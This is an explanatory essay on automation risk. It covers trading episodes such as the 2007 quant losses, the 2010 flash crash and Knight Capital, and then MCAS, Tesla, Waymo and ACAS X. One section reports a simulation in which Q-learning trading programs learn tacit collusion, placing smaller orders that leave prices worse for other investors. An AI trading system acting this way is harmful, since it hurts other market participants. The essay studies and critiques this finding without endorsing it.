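Khandani and Lo's tentative explanation for the losses at quantitative funds in August 2007 is that at least one large portfolio had to be sold quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments elsewhere. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions, some because they had broken borrowing and risk limits set by their lenders, which moved prices further. In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) add that firms which normally stood ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew money from the market, starting on 8 August.

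The funds held similar shares because they had applied similar methods to the same historical data, and many used risk models from the same few vendors. Their behaviour was therefore correlated, and debt made this worse. Some of the real funds probably used models fitted to data, which makes them an imperfect baseline for trading without machine learning, but the one-line rule reproduces the losses without any learning.

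### May 2010: a seller that ignored the price

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program with a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

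The high volume that afternoon didn't mean that there were plenty of buyers, as it usually does. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, were passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Under the 9% rule, those trades alone would have added about 2,400 contracts to the amount the program aimed to sell.

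By 2:45 pm, buy orders waiting in the market had dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Individual shares were disrupted more severely, with over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities taking place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

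Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept trading much as they had on the previous three days. But they and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb anything close to 75,000. According to Aldridge's (2026) summary of the research in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it. The seller's role is still disputed. The data company Nanex argues that the seller's program never placed orders that demanded an immediate sale, while other researchers found that half of its orders did.

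If the official account is right, the 2010 flash crash happened mainly because a program had the authority to sell $4.1 billion of contracts at any price. Fast programs that reacted to each other then made the crash worse. Opacity in the selling program was not a cause, because its rule can be stated in one sentence.

### August 2012: Knight Capital on its own

Knight Capital, a large American broker, eventually lost more than $460 million because of a malfunction in its own order router. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight had moved a section of the router's code in 2005, which broke an old function that the firm no longer used but had never removed. In July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August some customer orders triggered the old function. The router no longer tracked whether it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes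 it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight also lacked an adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in, and it had not linked the account that received the shares to automatic limits on the firm's total exposure. The router could therefore trade on a very large scale with no working independent limit, although American rules had required such controls since 2010.

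### Where firms put AI now

FMSB sorts the uses of AI in trading into three categories by how close they come to the market:

- Support tools help staff, for example by turning a trade request in a chat message into a ticket. They typically don't affect the market directly.
- Inputs supply numbers to a larger system. The volume-weighted-price algorithm described earlier belongs here.
- System logic makes some of the decisions. A smart order router, for instance, can use AI to choose which exchange receives each part of an order. Each choice may be simple, but the router makes it very often and very fast.

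FMSB's members most often mention using AI for inputs. FMSB adds that firms were already using routers of this kind at scale before the recent advances in AI. It also says that no market-facing AI is currently fully autonomous and that it knows of no generative AI used in direct trading.

The distinction between an input and a decision is less clear than these categories suggest. Suppose conventional code buys a share whenever the forecast is 0.1% above the current price. The code sends the order, but the forecast in effect determines whether it does. AI has a larger role in FMSB's own example of a currency dealer. Language models turn news into signals, other models use the signals to predict prices, and a program trained by trial and error adjusts the prices that clients see. FMSB accepts that AI has "in some instances changed the risk profile" of this system and heightened some risks,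 though it considers them well managed.

Regulators' surveys broadly support FMSB on autonomy but not on how new AI is in markets. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, 75% already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. That survey covers everything from insurance to fraud detection, whereas the Dutch markets regulator, AFM, looked specifically at trading. It reported in 2023 that firms trading on their own account used machine learning in an estimated 80% to 100% of their algorithms. FMSB calls the use of more advanced AI in markets "relatively nascent", which can be true alongside AFM's estimate because FMSB's analysis leaves out the simpler techniques.

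### Limits that don't depend on the model

Whatever a model recommends, its orders have to pass through controls before they reach an exchange. In the EU these controls are a legal duty under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6. A firm that trades by algorithm must have, among other things:

- price collars, which block orders too far from a reference price
- maximum order values and volumes, and a cap on the number of messages sent to an exchange
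- a throttle that stops a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a person restarts it
- a kill function that can cancel all of the firm's unexecuted orders at once
- real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of a problem

FMSB also lists limits on a firm's positions and losses. A maximum order size of 10,000 shares stops an order for a million whether a neural network, a regression or a typing error produced it. The argument from controls is strongest here, and the Knight case supports it. If Knight had limited its router to 100 orders for each customer order, the router would have stopped after 21,200 orders instead of 4 million.

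The same controls would have done little in 2010. A price collar compares each order with a recent market price, and that price was falling, so each small sale would have looked normal. A kill function cancels a firm's buy orders along with its sell orders, which protects the firm but leaves the market with fewer buyers. The share market lost buyers in a similar way that afternoon. WatersTechnology reports that many firms that usually offered to buy and sell held back once their systems reached their safety thresholds.

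Limits on losses and borrowing can do more harm, because they make firms sell. Suppose a fund owns €100 million of shares, has borrowed €75 million of that, and may hold at most four times its own capital. If the shares fall 5%, its capital shrinks from €25 million to €20 million. It may now hold only €80 million of shares, so it has to sell €15 million of the €95 million it has left. Suppose also that every €100 million of sales pushes the price down by 1%, which may force another round of sales:

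| | One fund holds the shares | Twenty such funds hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Forced sales in the first round | €15 million | €300 million |
| Further fall in price after that round | 0.15% | 3% |
| Total fall once the selling stops | about 5.1% | about 10% |

The limit, which is the same in both columns, is harmless when one fund has to obey it but doubles the fall when twenty funds do. Khandani and Lo describe the rush to cut risk in 2007 as "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

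A control that applies to a whole market can interrupt such a spiral, as the five-second pause in futures trading did in 2010. But the pause covered only the futures contract, and many of the absurd share prices came afterwards. American regulators later introduced price bands for individual shares. Permanently slowing a market is less attractive. Taiwan used to collect orders and match them every few seconds, and Aldridge cites research showing that shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade after it switched to continuous trading in 2020.

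So limits outside the model are good protection against one firm's mistakes, with or without AI. But they don't show whether AI makes many firms more likely to reach their limits at the same time. FMSB replies that correlated strategies are a familiar problem for any highly automated trader, and that firms deal with it when they validate and monitor their models. But a firm can only validate its own model, and in 2007 few funds realised how many others held the same portfolio.

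### Simulated traders that learn to hold back

Investigators traced Knight's losses to old code, but nobody has yet traced a market crash to machine learning. Most of the evidence on the risks machine learning adds comes from simulations. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes the most detailed of these, which used Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as in the pricing experiments.

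In the main set-up, two programs trade a new asset in every round. Each is told what the asset will be worth at the end of the round and chooses one of 15 order sizes. Some other traders buy and sell at random, others respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. If the asset is cheap, a program can profit by buying a lot of it, but large orders push up the price for both programs. Their combined profit would be highest if both placed small orders, but either could earn more in a single round by placing a larger one.

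The programs can't communicate and have no access to each other's orders. Each receives only the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, and keeps a table of 46,500 estimates of what each order size will earn in each situation. Even so, the programs learned to earn more by placing smaller orders than competitors would, and they did this in two ways.

When there is little random trading and many traders respond only to the price, the price shows whether somebody placed a large order. The programs then learn a price-trigger strategy, in which they trade cautiously as long as the price moves moderately and switch to large orders after it moves sharply. A program that places a large order to make more profit therefore sets off a period of fierce competition that costs it money.

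When random trading is heavy, the price is a poor guide to what the other program did, so this strategy fails. The programs still end up favouring small orders because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose large orders earn €2 on average and small ones €1, but the results of large orders vary much more. If a program's early large orders happen to do well, it places more of them, and its estimate of their average profit falls towards €2. If they happen to do badly, it stops placing them, so its estimate stays too low. Dou and colleagues call the strategy "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity".

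Both mechanisms made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less accurate. The second is a particularly awkward kind of correlated behaviour, because programs that learn in the same way can share the bias even without a common vendor or training data. The controls in RTS 6 would not detect either mechanism, since the programs cause the harm by placing orders that are too small.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be collusion without any agreement or intent. This is a reasonable objection to the word "collusion". Dou and colleagues accept that the second mechanism may not count under a stricter definition, but other investors get worse prices either way.

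A better reason for doubt is that the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during American trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take over 8,000. At a thousand rounds per second, they would take about six hours and eight and a half years. But the programs learn the asset's true value at the end of every round, and real traders don't learn a share's true value every millisecond.

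Competition should also weaken the effect. Collusion declined as the number of programs grew, and under the second mechanism a trader without the bias could profit by placing larger orders. Dou and colleagues compare their programs with ideal competitors, not with the hand-written programs that firms used before. Their results show that learning can produce this behaviour, but not how much worse it would make a market that is already automated.

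### Do language models follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve tested whether language models herd when they trade. They repeated a classic laboratory experiment with models in place of people. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. Traders herd if they ignore their own hint and copy the others. The models relied more on their own hints than people had, and herded less. But when explicitly told to maximise profit, they could be led to herd in situations where following others is profitable.

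This is good news about one cause of bubbles, but it is less relevant to the 2007 losses, because those funds had reached similar portfolios separately rather than by copying each other's trades. If a hundred firms gave the same news to the same language model, all of them might sell within a minute without looking at each other's trades, which would not count as herding under the experiment's definition. Traders in the experiment also get different hints, while much of the information in real markets is public. People are also the wrong baseline for firms that already use trading programs.

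Experiments with whole markets point in different directions:

- In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more models there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's real value, and this held for all three model families tested.
- In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), markets of language models were worse than markets of people at reaching the price where supply meets demand.
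- In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), models reproduced well-known habits of human investors, and prompts that encouraged those habits made bubbles worse.
- *Machine Spirits* (2026) found such varied behaviour that it is hard to know in advance whether a bubble will form.

The first result is less reassuring than it looks because almost any sensible strategy beats random trading. It also depends on the models judging the asset's value correctly, as they did in that experiment. Models that shared a wrong estimate would push the price towards the wrong value just as efficiently. The experiments suggest that AI traders' effect on a market depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the market itself, so it is premature to say that they generally stabilise or destabilise markets. *Dissecting AI Trading* leaves open whether its findings apply to markets that mix AI with human traders.

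The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes the scenario closest to what happened in 2007, in which agents built on similar models reach their stop-loss levels together and all sell. It calls such risks "mechanistically plausible", which is fair, because the same mechanism has already made funds without language models sell together.

### What the authorities say, and the reply

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the whole financial system. In April 2025, it warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, especially if many of them relied on the same few models or data sources. It also warned that a model might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely.

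In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund said it expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times but possibly more volatile under stress, and advised authorities to check whether their trading halts and margin rules were still suitable. It found that exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds took more than a year. This shows that AI-driven funds trade more, but not that they sell at the same time. The IMF compared them with funds that mostly have human managers, rather than with older quantitative funds.

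In 2024 the Financial Stability Board listed correlated markets among the main dangers of AI, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and poorly governed models. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these dangers and lacked much of the data they needed. This was the background to the draft guidance that MFA opposed in 2026.

FMSB says systemic risk from AI appears limited for now, because people still supervise the models and independent controls stand between the models and the market. It says this would change if a system worked without supervision, or if firms put AI into the control layer. The second condition deserves more attention than it gets, because using a learned component to set the limits removes the main defence against other learned components.

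But the first condition is weaker protection than FMSB suggests. The funds of 2007 had experienced managers who watched their losses closely and could overrule the models, and many of them intervened by selling.

The two sides could settle part of this argument with existing data. EU rules require trading venues to be able to identify which algorithm produced an order. If firms also had to report when they replaced a conventional component with a learned one, regulators could check whether the firms' orders became more alike after the change, particularly on days when prices fell sharply. No single firm can run that comparison, because it can't see its competitors' orders.

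## Autonomy upgrades: when the system may do more on its own

Neither Knight Capital's order router nor the program that sold $4.1 billion of futures in 2010 contained a learned component. Both did great damage because their owners let them trade fast with little to stop them. Systems upgraded with AI are often given more authority as well, so after an accident people may blame the AI when the cause was the decision to let the system act alone. Cars and aircraft help to separate the effects of AI from those of authority, because engineers have sometimes increased a system's authority or changed its technique without doing the other.

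A system's authority depends on what it controls, how far and how fast it can change what it controls, and who can stop it. A cruise control that can only ease off the accelerator has little authority. One that can brake hard has more, especially if nobody is in the driver's seat.

*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) ranks automation in nuclear plants by who holds control. At the lower levels, a person decides, perhaps with advice from software. At the higher levels, person and machine share control, or the machine runs the process while a person watches and steps in during an emergency. Mascherona and colleagues argue that the essential test for these shared arrangements is whether control can pass between machine and person at acceptable risk. For example, the machine may alert the person too late, or the person may take over without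 knowing what state the plant is in. At the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 2010, a switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod went wrong, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

### MCAS: more authority without any AI

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, this made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow. Boeing corrected the feel with MCAS, software that followed hand-written rules. When a sensor showed that the nose was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

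False readings from one sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee traced how the software's authority grew. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds, so Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Part of the increase was needed because the same movement has less effect at lower speeds. But the limit applied to each activation separately. If the pilot corrected the movement and let go of the switch, MCAS could start again five seconds later, and on the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times.

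The higher limit also made the pilots' reaction time much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second. At that speed, one mistaken activation would move it this far before the pilots responded:

| Time until the pilots respond | With a limit of 0.6 degrees | With a limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 8 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.2 degrees |
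| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Under the new limit, pilots who took ten seconds instead of four would have more than twice as much movement to undo, whereas under the old limit the extra time made no difference.

The four-second figure comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review of the certification by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond that quickly, in line with FAA guidance for test flights. According to Malaysiakini, Indonesian investigators found that two Lion Air crews who faced the fault took about eight seconds. Boeing never told the FAA that in 2012 one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic".

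Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. One Lion Air crew did this and landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew got the same false readings and could have stopped MCAS the same way, but they did not find the solution and the aircraft crashed.

### How "an addition to Speed Trim" shaped the safety review

Earlier 737s had software called the Speed Trim System that moved the stabiliser by itself. In 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS, and one wrote afterwards that stressing its novelty might mean "greater certification and training impact". The employees planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, and the Boeing employee who represented the FAA's interests agreed.

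The House Transportation Committee accepts that this same-function argument was technically accurate. Boeing replied that it had never hidden MCAS, and that its staff had repeatedly named it to regulators and called it new. But the same-function description seems to have influenced how much attention the software received. According to Insurance Journal (2020), only two lines of text mentioned MCAS among 482 slides at a technical meeting in May 2012.

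The 2016 redesign got less scrutiny than it needed. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent documents detailing MCAS's increase in power to the FAA (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing says it told regulators several times that MCAS now worked at low speeds. Indonesian investigators found that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment had specified (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019).

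The Joint Authorities Technical Review found a deeper problem in the certification rules, which required reviewers to examine each change and the areas it affected. The sensor that measures the aircraft's angle to the air had not changed, and MCAS did not affect it, so the rules did not require reviewers to examine it. But MCAS now relied on that sensor, so a false reading that used to produce mainly misleading displays and warnings could also make MCAS push the nose down. The experts recommended that reviewers also examine the areas that affect a change.

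*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes how Boeing rated the danger of MCAS acting by mistake as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing kept that rating after new simulator tests in 2016. The tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure behind it, so pilots in the simulator didn't face the shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings that distracted the real crews. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests had included movement up to the software's limit of 2.5 degrees, but AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing hadn't tested the full 2.5 degrees.

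All of this could happen with an AI upgrade, since engineers can just as easily describe a learned component as an improvement to an existing function. The US Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* reached a similar conclusion about new technology in general, finding that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with adding it to existing aircraft models.

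Boeing fixed MCAS mainly by reducing its authority. The new version compares two sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the nose points too high, and it must stop before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft with the column alone. The FAA also required that safety no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing had built similar limits before the crashes. An earlier MCAS on a military tanker used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the column.

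### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

The guidance assumes that pilots react within three seconds. The experts traced it back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Autopilots have since become more reliable, so pilots may no longer watch them as closely. The experts also cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to react than the guidance assumes, even when they expected something to go wrong.

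Drivers also vary a great deal in how quickly they take back control. In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over from a simulated self-driving car on a motorway when there was no emergency. The fastest took about two seconds and the slowest about 26. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about half a mile in 26 seconds.

People also pay less attention as they get used to a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers, and MIT studied drivers who borrowed a car for a month. Ten of them had a Volvo that controlled its speed and kept itself in the lane. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as at the beginning. In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot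 and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles.

A more reliable system can therefore be more dangerous if a person has to catch its remaining errors. In this example with invented numbers, an upgrade makes a car's software a hundred times more reliable:

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per million miles | 100,000 | 1,000 |
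| Errors that the driver fails to correct | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |

Before the upgrade, the driver has to intervene every ten miles and hardly dares to look away. Afterwards, the car drives for weeks without a serious mistake, and the driver starts reading messages. The upgrade makes the car safer only if the driver still catches more than 999 of every 1,000 errors.

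This is a serious problem for the argument that nothing changes because a human remains in charge. Wood and Rebera point out that people can also fail as supervisors because they don't understand the system, can't follow every step or are physically too slow. They think another machine may sometimes be the better supervisor. Machines already do this job well in ordinary cars, where automatic emergency braking software monitors the driver. IIHS found that it cuts rear-end crashes by about half.

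### Tesla replaces its driving code

Bitkom, a German industry association, says in *AI Act Simplification* that existing vehicle-approval rules already cover all relevant aspects of AI in driver assistance and autonomous driving. Tesla's system is a good test of whether a change of technique matters, because the company replaced most of its driving code but left the driver formally in charge.

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving system needs a driver to supervise it in privately owned cars. Until early 2024, neural networks identified lanes, cars and pedestrians in the camera images, and code written mostly by hand decided how to drive. On city streets, version 12 replaced this code with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips. Tesla said the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Tesla extended the approach to motorways later that year.

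The driver's legal duty stayed the same, but Tesla soon relaxed the supervision. The car had regularly prompted drivers to apply a little force to the steering wheel. From mid-2024, it could skip these prompts as long as a cabin camera detected that they were watching the road. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the latest version would allow drivers to text in some traffic conditions, although most US states ban texting at the wheel. Tesla had also started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. In January 2026, it began carrying some passengers without the employee.

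The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has dealt with problems from before and after the change:

| | Main driving technique | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, February 2022 | Hand-written code | A setting let cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour |
| Recall, February 2023 | Hand-written code | Cars could cross junctions unsafely, for example by going straight on from a turn-only lane |
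| Investigation, October 2024 | Both | Four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian |
| Investigation, October 2025 | Neural network in recent versions | 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries |

Cars broke the rules at junctions under both techniques, so the neural network did not introduce this kind of failure. It is unclear from these numbers whether such failures became more common, because the regulator gave no figure for miles driven with the system. The 2025 investigation covers about 2.9 million cars, but many of their owners rarely or never use the system.

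The repair may have become harder, though. In 2022 Tesla's engineers could switch off the setting that allowed rolling stops. A network that learns from human drivers may pick up the same habit, and the engineers would then have to retrain and retest it because there is no setting to change.

NHTSA's largest investigation concerned Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, and focused on driver supervision. The regulator reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes it examined more closely, the danger had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways.

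In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and checks. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but accepted the recall to settle the matter. In April 2024 NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the remedy was good enough, after 20 crashes involving cars that had received it.

Tesla's main reply is that its cars crash less often with Autopilot on. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles with Autopilot and one for every 1.29 million miles without it. The American average was about one for every 670,000 miles. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash even if Autopilot switched off up to five seconds before impact. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

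Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for this difference. Cars with Autopilot on had appeared to crash 43% less often than Teslas with only active safety features such as emergency braking. After he accounted for the type of road, the gap shrank to 10%. Tesla drivers also tend to be older than average, and therefore less likely to crash, so comparing them with the public makes the cars look safer than they are.

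Insurers have found little benefit in similar systems from other companies. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported on Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches. They found no convincing evidence that it prevented crashes beyond what the cars' simpler safety features already achieved. IIHS therefore regards partial automation as a convenience. The same year it rated the safeguards against inattention in 14 such systems. It rated none good and 11 poor, including those in Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

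Neither Tesla's figures nor the insurers' studies show what happened when the neural network replaced the code. Tesla's quarterly reports don't separate software versions, and most of the insurers' data come from other manufacturers. Even a comparison of crash rates before and after version 12 would mix the effects of the neural network and less demanding supervision, because Tesla introduced them within months of each other.

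The changes may also be connected. If Tesla relaxed supervision because the neural network drove better, then adding AI led to the system's additional authority. Whatever the reason, approval rules that test only the software could miss the effect of relaxing supervision.

### Waymo removes the driver

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, gives its cars far more authority, letting them carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Remote staff can respond to a car's requests for guidance, but Waymo says they don't drive it.

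These cars have a very good safety record even though they have the most authority, so more authority does not always mean more danger. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 they had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo still reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to cover more than twice that distance, 275 million miles, without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers on that measure.

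Human drivers are also the wrong baseline for an automation upgrade, which should be compared with the less automated system it replaces. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re comes closer to that comparison by including people driving recent models, many of which have driver assistance such as emergency braking. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine insurance claims for property damage and two for injuries, while ordinary drivers would have led to about 78 and 26. Compared with the drivers of recent models, Waymo still had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

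One likely reason is that Waymo's engineers could not count on a driver to correct errors, so they had to make the car handle them itself. But Waymo also uses more types of sensor than Tesla and limits its cars to areas it has mapped in detail. The studies can't show how much each of these contributes, or what would happen if Waymo put an inattentive supervisor behind the wheel.

The cars have new problems too. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 of them because they could pass school buses that had stopped for children. One software flaw affected the whole fleet, as in the earlier example of 200 junctions. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. So many requests came in at once that cars stood waiting and blocked streets.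 The need for human approval had caused the jam, so part of Waymo's fix was a software update that let the cars proceed more decisively on their own.

### ACAS X: a new technique with the same authority

Aircraft collision avoidance is the opposite case to MCAS. Large airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Roughly, its hand-written rules estimate how many seconds remain until the aircraft are closest and how far apart they will be then. If both numbers are too small, the system picks a manoeuvre that should keep them apart.

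Its successor, ACAS X, gives pilots similar instructions, and on most aircraft the pilots still have to carry them out. But nobody wrote its rules by hand. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed a method that starts with a model of how two aircraft might move from one second to the next. The developers assign a very high cost to a near-collision and small costs to alerts and changes of instruction. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates the cheapest action in each situation:

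cost of an action = its immediate cost + average of the lowest possible costs in the situations that may follow

Suppose a near-collision costs 10,000 points and an alert costs 1. The system can alert now or wait one step and alert then if the aircraft are still converging. With invented probabilities:

| | Aircraft far apart | Aircraft close together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near-collision after an alert now | 0.01% | 0.05% |
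| Cost of alerting now | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Chance that they are still converging one step later | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of a near-collision after an alert then | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Cost of waiting | 5% × (1 + 2) = 0.15 | 90% × (1 + 10) = 9.9 |

The system waits in the first case because the danger will probably pass by itself, and it alerts in the second. The real calculation covers millions of combinations of height, vertical speed and time, and the computer stores the results in a table. Because its measurements are uncertain, the system in flight looks up the results for several possible positions of the other aircraft and averages them.

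When Lincoln Laboratory simulated many encounters based on radar records, ACAS X had a lower collision risk than TCAS II and gave fewer unnecessary alerts. A designer could easily achieve either one alone by alerting earlier or later, so achieving both is a real improvement. Fewer false alarms may also help pilots supervise the system, because they have less reason to distrust the remaining alerts. But the results depend on how realistically the developers modelled the encounters and the pilots' responses.

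A drawback of the technique is that an engineer can read the developers' goals in the list of penalties but not in a table with millions of entries. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out mathematically when each instruction is safe under certain assumptions. In 2015 they reported cases in which the version of ACAS X then under development gave advice that conflicted with their proof. Engineers compressed the tables of the drone version of ACAS X into the 45 neural networks that Katz's team later examined.

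### What the cases can separate

| | Technique | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS, 2016 redesign | Hand-written before and after | Increased | Two fatal crashes |
| MCAS, after the crashes | Hand-written before and after | Reduced | The FAA let the aircraft fly again |
| ACAS X | Optimised table replaced hand-written rules | Unchanged | Lower simulated risk with fewer unnecessary alerts |
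| Tesla, version 12 | Neural network replaced most of the driving code | Formally unchanged, with looser supervision | Effect on crashes unknown |
| Waymo | Includes learned components | No driver | Far fewer crashes than human drivers |

MCAS shows that giving an automated system more authority can make it much more dangerous, even without AI. Boeing's reliance on one sensor, and on fast reactions from pilots who had not been told about the software, also contributed. But a mistaken signal could do far less damage under the earlier limit, and the fix consisted largely of new limits.

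ACAS X suggests that a new technique can change a system's risk, in this case for the better, without changing its authority. That counts against the argument that risk lies only in the task. But ACAS X isn't evidence of how a learned component would behave in its place, because the developers calculated the table from a model instead of training it on examples of good advice.

Waymo's record shows that a system with great authority can be safe, at least when its engineers have planned for it to operate without a driver. Comparing Waymo with Tesla can't show whether having no driver helped, because the companies also use different sensors, software and roads.

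The most useful missing evidence would compare a learned component with the code it replaced, in the same cars, on the same roads and with equally attentive drivers. Tesla was well placed to make this comparison in 2024 because it updates its cars' software over the internet. It could have given version 12 to a random half of its customers for a few months, kept the same attention checks for everyone, and counted the crashes in each group.
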